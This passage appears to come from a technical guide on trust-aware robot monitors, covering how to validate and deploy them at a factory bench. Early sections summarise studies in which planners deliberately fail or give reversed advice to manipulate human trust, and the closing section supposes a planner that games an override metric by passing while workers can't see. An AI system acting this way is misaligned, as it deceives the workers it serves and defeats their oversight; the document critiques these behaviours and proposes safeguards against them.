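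The robot never failed in these experiments, so every takeover was unnecessary. The researchers then simulated a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try scores $0.1 \times 3 - 0.9 \times 9$, or −7.8 points on average, so the person should take over. The researchers also allowed the robot to fail on purpose and reduced the reward for bottles. With these changes, the planner had the robot reach for the can first to see whether the person would step in. If they didn't, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles to lower their trust, so that they would stop it from taking the glass. This strategy averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a planner that maximised trust.

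The simulation is a good argument against using trust as a target, since the planner that maximised trust did worse. It is a much weaker argument for deliberate failure, because dropping a bottle carries no penalty in the model. At a bench, a dropped bottle could hurt someone's foot, and the EU's Machinery Regulation requires that parts held by a machine don't fall. The paper itself recommends that a robot tell people when they trust it too much, and it turned to deliberate failures because its arm couldn't speak. A screen reading "this arm drops most glasses" would give people the same warning without breaking anything or misleading anyone.

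Even the bottles-first strategy can encourage too much trust, because success with plastic bottles is weak evidence that the robot can lift a wine glass. The planner scores higher when people generalise too far and when they intervene less, but their interventions are a safeguard and one of the monitor's main sources of evidence. If the arm at the bench began every shift with easy parts, workers might stop checking just before the difficult ones arrived.

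*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) shows how a planner can come to exploit distrust. In the simulation, a robot advises a person whether to put on protective gear before entering each of 15 sites. The paper compares two assumptions about people with low trust. One is that they ignore the advice and decide for themselves, and the other is that they do the opposite of what the robot advises. Under the second assumption, low trust is almost as useful to the planner as high trust. When trust is low, the best policy is to recommend the opposite of the intended action. This bad advice reduces trust further, which makes the person more likely to do the opposite again.

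Under the first assumption, the planner had nothing to gain by giving misleading advice. The manipulation therefore depended on an assumption about people, and the study didn't test whether people behave that way towards robots. A wrong assumption also lowered the score. With an accurate robot, an initial trust of 0.33 and people who decided for themselves, the average score was −711 when the planner assumed they would do so and −809 when it wrongly assumed they would do the opposite of its advice.

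To discourage the manipulation, Guo and colleagues added a bonus for actions that increase trust. The bonus is about 30 points at the first site and shrinks to almost nothing by the fifteenth. It made honest advice the best choice in most situations, but the manipulation returned at the last site, where the bonus was too small to matter. When trust started high, honesty barely lowered the average score. When trust started low and people did the opposite of the advice, the average score fell from −768 to −833, and final trust rose from 0.22 to 0.35.

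Critics can fairly call some of these strategies manipulation, because they work by giving the worker false evidence. One test is whether a strategy would still work if the worker knew about it. Starting with easy parts mostly passes, since the robot's successes are real and an informed worker can decide how much they prove. Deliberate drops and reversed advice fail, because a worker who knew about them would disregard them. A single deliberate failure may be in the worker's interest if it is harmless and prevents a serious one, but a worker who discovers that the arm sometimes fails on purpose can no longer learn from its failures.

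A planner rewarded for honesty may still mislead workers if the reward is too small, so a firm rule is safer. The planner that failed on purpose could do so only because the researchers had included deliberate failure in its list of actions. A builder can leave that action out and require any advice or announcement to match the software's best estimate. If workers need practice at catching bad grips, the workplace can run an announced drill with dummy parts. The planner can still use its estimate of the worker's trust to decide when to show the arm's record or ask for a check, since both give the worker accurate information.

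## Testing the monitor before and after installation

A builder can do much of the testing before the monitor affects the robot's behaviour. With recorded shifts, the builder can check whether the monitor's signals remain accurate for new people and whether its probabilities match how often the predicted events occur. To find out whether acting on the signals helps, the builder needs to run a trial with working operators and stage rare events, because few will happen on their own.

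Suppose the monitor at the bench estimates the probability that the worker will stop each pass before it begins. The monitor uses the robot's log and the worker's earlier choices, but no data about the worker's body.

### New people, new days, new tasks

A signal has to track its reference measure in people who contributed no training data. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) explains why with four imaginary people. Two are healthy and walk at 1 m/s and 0.4 m/s, and two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 m/s and 0.2 m/s. These speeds are almost useless for diagnosing a fifth person. But a classifier trained on nine of each person's ten recordings gets the tenth right every time, because the speed identifies the person and the training data include that person's diagnosis.

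Saeb and colleagues then measured the effect on real data, using a phone's motion sensors to recognise six activities such as sitting and climbing stairs. When they split the recordings at random, the error was about 2% however many people took part. When they tested on people who were not in the training data, the error was 27% with two people and about 7% with 30. The random split understates the error most when there are few people, as is usual in research on trust.

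Recognising the worker would help the monitor answer correctly, but not every time, because stops at the bench vary from pass to pass. *Understanding Cognitive States from Head & Hand Motion Data* (2025) covers a similar case, in which software used head and hand movements to detect when people in virtual reality were reading, hesitating, confused or ready to act. When the training data included earlier recordings of the same person, the best model's F1 was 0.426, about the same as human observers achieved. For people who were not in the training data, it fell to 0.307, and the F1 for hesitation alone fell from 0.659 to 0.383. The first split was by time, so overlapping windows cannot explain the gap. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* reports that published work commonly puts EEG segments from the same person in both the training and test sets. In the pouring study,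 too, the same person's choices could fall on both sides of the split.

The right split depends on what will be new when the monitor is in use.

| What will be new | What to hold out | At the bench |
|---|---|---|
| The person | All data from one person at a time | A new employee or a visitor |
| The day | The last weeks of everyone's data | The regular operators next month |
| The task | All data from one task | Pours, after training on handovers |
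| The site | All data from one site | A second cell in another factory |

With twelve operators, the builder trains the model on eleven, tests it on the twelfth, and repeats this until each has been the test case. Everything derived from data, including the scaling of the inputs, the choice of inputs and any synthetic examples, has to come from the eleven. *Your Eyes Controlled the Game* (2025) describes this procedure with 74 people. The study tuned the model on a tenth of each training set and fixed the scaling in advance, so the software could run on a new person without first taking a resting measurement. Santos, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Subject-Held-Out Evaluation of Deep Ground Reaction Force Estimators Across Two Laboratories*, also kept each person's data entirely in either the training or the tuning set, which is sensible because tuning on people already in the training set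 favours settings that work by recognising them.

They studied software that estimates the force of people's feet on the floor from their movements. For one model, random splitting raised the share of variation explained from 0.65 to 0.79 on data from people lifting and moving patients. On those data, the choice of split mattered more than the choice of model. When Santos and colleagues trained models in one laboratory and tested them in another, the models did worse than always guessing the average. The laboratories differed in tasks, equipment and people, so the result doesn't show which difference caused the poor performance, but it is a strong reason to retest a monitor at every new site.

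Holding out later days for testing may matter less. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), a benchmark for software that reads brain activity from blood oxygen, compared shuffled trials with consecutive blocks from the same person. Average accuracy fell only from 59.9% to 58.6%, and most of the drop came from four unusual tasks. However, the preprocessing had removed slow drift, so a monitor that skips this step could lose more accuracy.

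The results should list every operator separately. If accuracy averages 74% across the twelve operators, with a standard deviation of 9 points, the 95% interval for the average is about 68% to 80%. Recording thousands more passes from the same people would barely narrow this interval.

Even this test gives overly optimistic results if the builder keeps changing the software after seeing them. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* recommends a completely isolated test set, or a new study with a plan registered in advance. A small workplace can hardly spare three of its twelve operators for a final test, so it could test the monitor on the next few people it hires instead, if the builder freezes the software before they start.

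### Are the probabilities right?

A signal can rank passes correctly and still give the wrong probabilities. To check, the builder groups passes by the probability the monitor gave and counts how many the workers stopped. Suppose 6,000 passes over 20 shifts give these results:

| Probability given | Passes | Stops expected | Stops observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 25 | 24 |
| 2% | 800 | 16 | 17 |
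| 10% | 200 | 20 | 8 |

The ranking is right, but workers stopped only 4% of the passes in the last group. With the earlier losses of 2 s for a needless slowdown and 40 s for a missed problem, the arm slows down when the predicted probability is above about 5%, so it would slow for all 200 passes. At a true rate of 4%, that would waste 384 s to save 320 s. The 95% interval for the true rate is 2% to 8%, which excludes 10% but is too wide to show whether slowing is worthwhile. The builder can correct the probabilities to match the observed rates, then check them again on new data.

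During this check the monitor should compute probabilities without acting on them. If the arm slowed down for the last group and workers then stopped fewer of those passes, a correct warning would look like a false one.

Conformal prediction addresses a different need, which is a threshold with a stated error rate. Suppose the monitor predicts the path of the worker's hand during each reach and records the largest distance between the predicted and the actual position. The builder collects $N$ such errors, sorts them from smallest to largest and uses the $k$-th as the threshold, where

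$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and $\alpha$ is the tolerated error rate. With 99 reaches and an $\alpha$ of 10%, $k$ is 90. If the 90th error is 0.14 m, the next reach will stay within 0.14 m of its prediction with a probability of at least 90%. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the reason: the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, and in 90 of them it is no larger than the 90th of the old errors. The arm can then keep an extra 0.14 m from the predicted path, on top of the certified distance.

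The argument needs no model of how people move, but it has limits. A tolerated error rate of 0.1% would require the 100th of 99 errors, which doesn't exist, so the builder would need at least 999 reaches. The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 99 reaches that the builder might have collected. For one particular set, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 84% to 95%. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, use a stricter version that replaces $\alpha$ with

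$$\bar\alpha = \alpha - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where $\delta$ is the tolerated chance of an unlucky calibration set. With 600 reaches and a $\delta$ of 5%, $\bar\alpha$ is 5%, so the builder uses the 570th error instead of the 541st.

Both versions assume that the old and new reaches are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. Ninety-nine reaches by one worker are not exchangeable with a reach by someone else. One remedy is to give each person a single score, such as the error that 90% of their reaches stay below. If twelve people are scored and the next operator comes from the same population, that operator's score has a 12/13, or 92%, chance of falling below the largest of the twelve.

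*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold for a two-armed robot, using only data from normal runs. It warns that successive measurements are correlated and that hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operators' behaviour weaken conformal prediction's guarantee.

Changes in behaviour are the hardest of these to avoid, because the robot causes some of them. If the arm starts to pass at 1.40 m instead of 1.10 m, the worker may lean farther out or reach earlier, and the old errors no longer apply to the new reaches. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because the threshold affects the robot's plan, which affects the behaviour that determines the threshold. They collect new data after each change of plan and meanwhile add a margin for the largest change in behaviour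 that the new plan could cause. If the wider pass could shift the worker's hand by at most 0.10 m, the threshold would rise from 0.14 m to 0.24 m until new data arrived.

The 0.10 m is the weak point because the method assumes that a small change in the robot's motion causes a proportionately small change in the person's, which is not true of a startled worker. Another approach adjusts the threshold continuously as errors occur, but *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) notes that this approach's guarantee holds only after a long warm-up with real people. Like the other signals, a conformal threshold should therefore only add to the certified distance.

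### Does acting on the signal help?

If workers do better with the monitor than without it, this may be because the arm slows down more often, regardless of which signal triggers the slowdowns. The trial therefore needs a third condition in which the arm makes the same interventions at random moments.

In *A Psychophysiological Assessment of the Efficacy of Event-Related Potentials and Electroencephalogram* (Prinzel, 1998), 36 people did a tracking task that switched between manual and automatic control. In the first group, each person's own EEG triggered the switches. One control group received the exact switching sequences from the first group, and another received random sequences. The first group made smaller errors and reported less workload than either control group, so the timing of the switches mattered as well as the switching itself.

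Each of the twelve operators at the bench works four shifts with no monitor, four with random slowdowns and four with the real monitor, which removes differences between people from the comparison. Two operators follow each of the six possible orders. The conditions change only between shifts, because a slowdown may affect how the worker reacts to the next few passes. If the monitor slows about 49 passes per shift, the random version slows the same number for equally long. The screen shows the same neutral message in both cases, and the certified limits stay on throughout.

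The builder should define the outcomes in advance. A near miss could be any occasion when the certified system had to stop the arm because the worker came too close. Trust calibration could be the gap between the success rate workers expect for pours and the true one. Suppose the trial gives these averages per shift, with near misses as totals:

| Outcome | No monitor | Random slowdowns | Real monitor |
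|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses in 48 shifts | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Overrides | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Sudden withdrawals | 6.0 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Lost time | 5.5 min | 5.9 min | 4.5 min |
| Overestimate of pours | 25 points | 25 points | 24 points |

Lost time includes 40 s per withdrawal, 30 s per override and 2 s per slowdown. The real monitor prevented 2.9 withdrawals per shift, but random slowdowns prevented 1.4, so only 1.5 were due to the signal. Without the random condition, the signal's effect would have appeared nearly twice as large. The monitor did not improve trust calibration, and there were too few near misses to compare. With twelve people, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference only if that difference is at least about 0.9 times its standard deviation between people.

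A trust rating would be a poor main outcome because, in the building-search experiment that Bhat and colleagues describe, the adaptive robot raised trust without significantly improving performance. Workers also need to explain their comfort ratings. In *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026), some participants took a robot's cautious stops for hesitation, which affected their ratings. The participants were young men from a mechanical engineering department who already trusted robots, so a factory crew may react differently.

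### Staging rare events

Twelve ordinary shifts may pass without a blocked camera or a second person at the bench. The builder therefore has to stage these events and decide in advance what counts as a pass.

| Event | How to stage it | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | A board hides the worker's hands from the camera | The monitor reports that it has no estimate, and the arm slows |
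| Abrupt replan | The order changes halfway to bin A | The screen shows the new bin before the arm turns |
| Dropped part | The gripper releases a foam dummy | The log records a failure, and the estimated success rate falls |
| Newcomer | Someone with no history takes over | The monitor uses cautious defaults, not the last worker's preferences |
| Two people | A colleague steps up to the bench | The arm keeps the wider clearance, and the log separates the two |

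Pagliarani and colleagues also recommend tests with delayed signals. The tests have to involve the whole system, because a fault in one part can cause a fault in another. Yang and colleagues describe a self-driving taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street because its perception software misread the situation and its planner then pulled the car over instead of keeping it still.

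Workers should know that the trial includes staged events, but not when they will happen. Knowing this will probably make them watch the arm more closely, so the trial is a better test of the monitor's response than of the workers' everyday attention.

A run without failures proves less than it seems to. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper 95% bound:

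$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test of 300 handovers has no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, which would still allow three failures per shift at this bench. A single failure in those 300 raises the bound to 1.6%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 handovers without a failure, or 100 shifts.

Staging occlusions takes less time than waiting for them to happen. If the monitor handles 20 staged occlusions correctly, its failure rate during occlusions is below 14%. If one logged handover in 1,000 includes an occlusion, the monitor mishandles occlusions in fewer than 1.4 of every 10,000 handovers. Reaching the same bound without staging would take more than 21,000 handovers. This assumes that real occlusions resemble the staged ones, so the builder should vary the position, duration and timing of each.

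### A profile instead of a score

Pagliarani and colleagues want evaluators to report each measure separately and state the users, tasks and conditions it applies to, rather than combining the results into one trustworthiness score. A change that improves one measure can worsen another. For example, a softer arm may hit with less force but be harder to control, and a more expressive robot may be easier to approach but raise expectations it can't meet.

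The profile below uses the earlier figures for the bench and illustrative figures for the hand-position threshold and the staged events. It applies to twelve trained operators and the current software.

| Measure | Result | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin above the protective distance | 0.01 m on the close pass, 0.31 m on the wide one | Use the wide pass by default |
| Reaches outside the hand-position threshold | 13% of 600, with 10% allowed | Recalibrate |
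| Predictability, worst case | Replan: 0.0007 of the straight path's likelihood | Announce the change before turning |
| Legibility | 65 of 100 people name bin B halfway | Show the bin on the screen |
| Preference | 12 of 300 passes stopped, 10 of them with brackets | Turn the sharp edge away |
| Expected minus actual success | Handovers −5 points, pours +25 | Weigh every cup |
| Reliance | One worker took 57 of 60 parts without a tug despite doubting the grip | Ask about habit and the production target |
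| Staged occlusions | 20 of 20 handled, failure rate below 14% | Stage more |

An average of these rows would have no clear meaning, and a smoother handover could raise it even if the crew kept trusting bad pours. Pagliarani and colleagues also ask for the typical gap between predicted and actual safety margins. Otherwise a builder could pass the test by setting a threshold so wide that nothing exceeds it.

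### Joining proofs to evidence from people

*The Trust-Safety Divide* (Salehi Fathabadi, 2025) argues that research on safety and research on trust have grown apart. Formal verification can prove mathematically that a system never breaks a stated rule under stated conditions, but few operators or inspectors can read the proof. Trust researchers know much about why people rely on machines, but they rarely connect that knowledge to such proofs. In one of the paper's examples, train operators override a control system that engineers have proved collision-free because they don't understand its decisions, which makes the railway less safe and less efficient.

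Salehi Fathabadi proposes "computational trust verification", which would prove properties related to trust alongside safety. In a sketch of the idea, an action is trustworthy if it is explainable to a user with a given level of expertise, predictable for the task, and safe within the setting's constraints.

The paper offers little direct evidence for the divide. It presents the railway case without data on overrides, and the surveys it cites concern AI in business, not robots. The divide is still easy to see in bench tests, where a formula gives the protective distance but there is no comparable formula for surprise.

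A builder could start to close this gap by pairing each proof with a test on people. For instance, engineers could prove that the planner never runs a path whose predictability score is below a set value. An experiment would then have to show that people can anticipate paths at that value. The proof covers every path the planner could choose, but it assumes that the score reflects what people can anticipate. The experiment tests that assumption on a few paths. Salehi Fathabadi lists this kind of validation among the open problems.

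The sketched definition also leaves out reliability. The arm could explain every pour, move exactly as expected and endanger nobody, but get 40% of the mixtures wrong. A fuller definition would include the success rate for each task and whether users know it.

### After installation

The calibration check should continue as long as the monitor is in use. If the hand-position threshold is set so that 10% of reaches exceed it, 300 reaches should produce about 30 exceptions. A count outside 20 to 40 should prompt an investigation. Workers' trust can also change over time, so the builder has to repeat the questions about expected success.

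After a software update, the builder can use the old recordings to test a new version of the monitor, but they can't show how people will react to new robot motion. If the update changes the motion, the monitor should run without acting for several shifts while the arm keeps its widest clearance. The builder then recalibrates and repeats the staged events before letting the monitor act again.

People may also learn to exploit the robot's caution. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) had 30 people drive in a simulator while an automated car tried to merge into their lane. Each person met each of three versions of the car 20 times. One yielded predictably, one was deliberately hard to predict, and one switched between the two. Drivers trusted the yielding car most, with a median rating of 5 out of 7, compared with 2 for the unpredictable car and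 3 for the switching one. But they gave way to it less and less over the 20 encounters.

A worker could similarly discover that pulling a hand back slows the arm, and do it to rest. Withdrawals would then rise with no change in the arm's motion. The worker may have a good reason, such as the pace being too fast, and a button to slow the pace would meet that need without distorting the signal. Making the arm unpredictable to keep people wary, as one of the cars did, would defeat the purpose of the monitor.

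Workers may instead stop responding to the alarms. Suppose the screen displays an instruction to tug the part after each alarm from the failure detector. If workers tug 35% of parts after an alarm and 33% of parts without one, the alarms have almost no effect. The builder should first check how often the alarms are right, since workers have little reason to obey a message that is usually wrong.

The most misleading case is a robot that improves the indicator without improving the interaction. Suppose engineers tune the planner to reduce overrides, and these fall from 3.0 to 1.5 per shift. The workers may like the new motion better, or the planner may have learned to make its close passes while the worker is bent over the assembly and can't see them. In the second case, withdrawals and near misses would not fall, and workers who later watched recordings of the passes they had allowed would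 object to as many as before. To distinguish the two cases, the builder needs a measure that isn't used to tune the planner or train the monitor, such as a monthly review of randomly chosen passes. If overrides fall for two months but the review shows no improvement, the engineers should restore the old planner and find out what the new one was doing.
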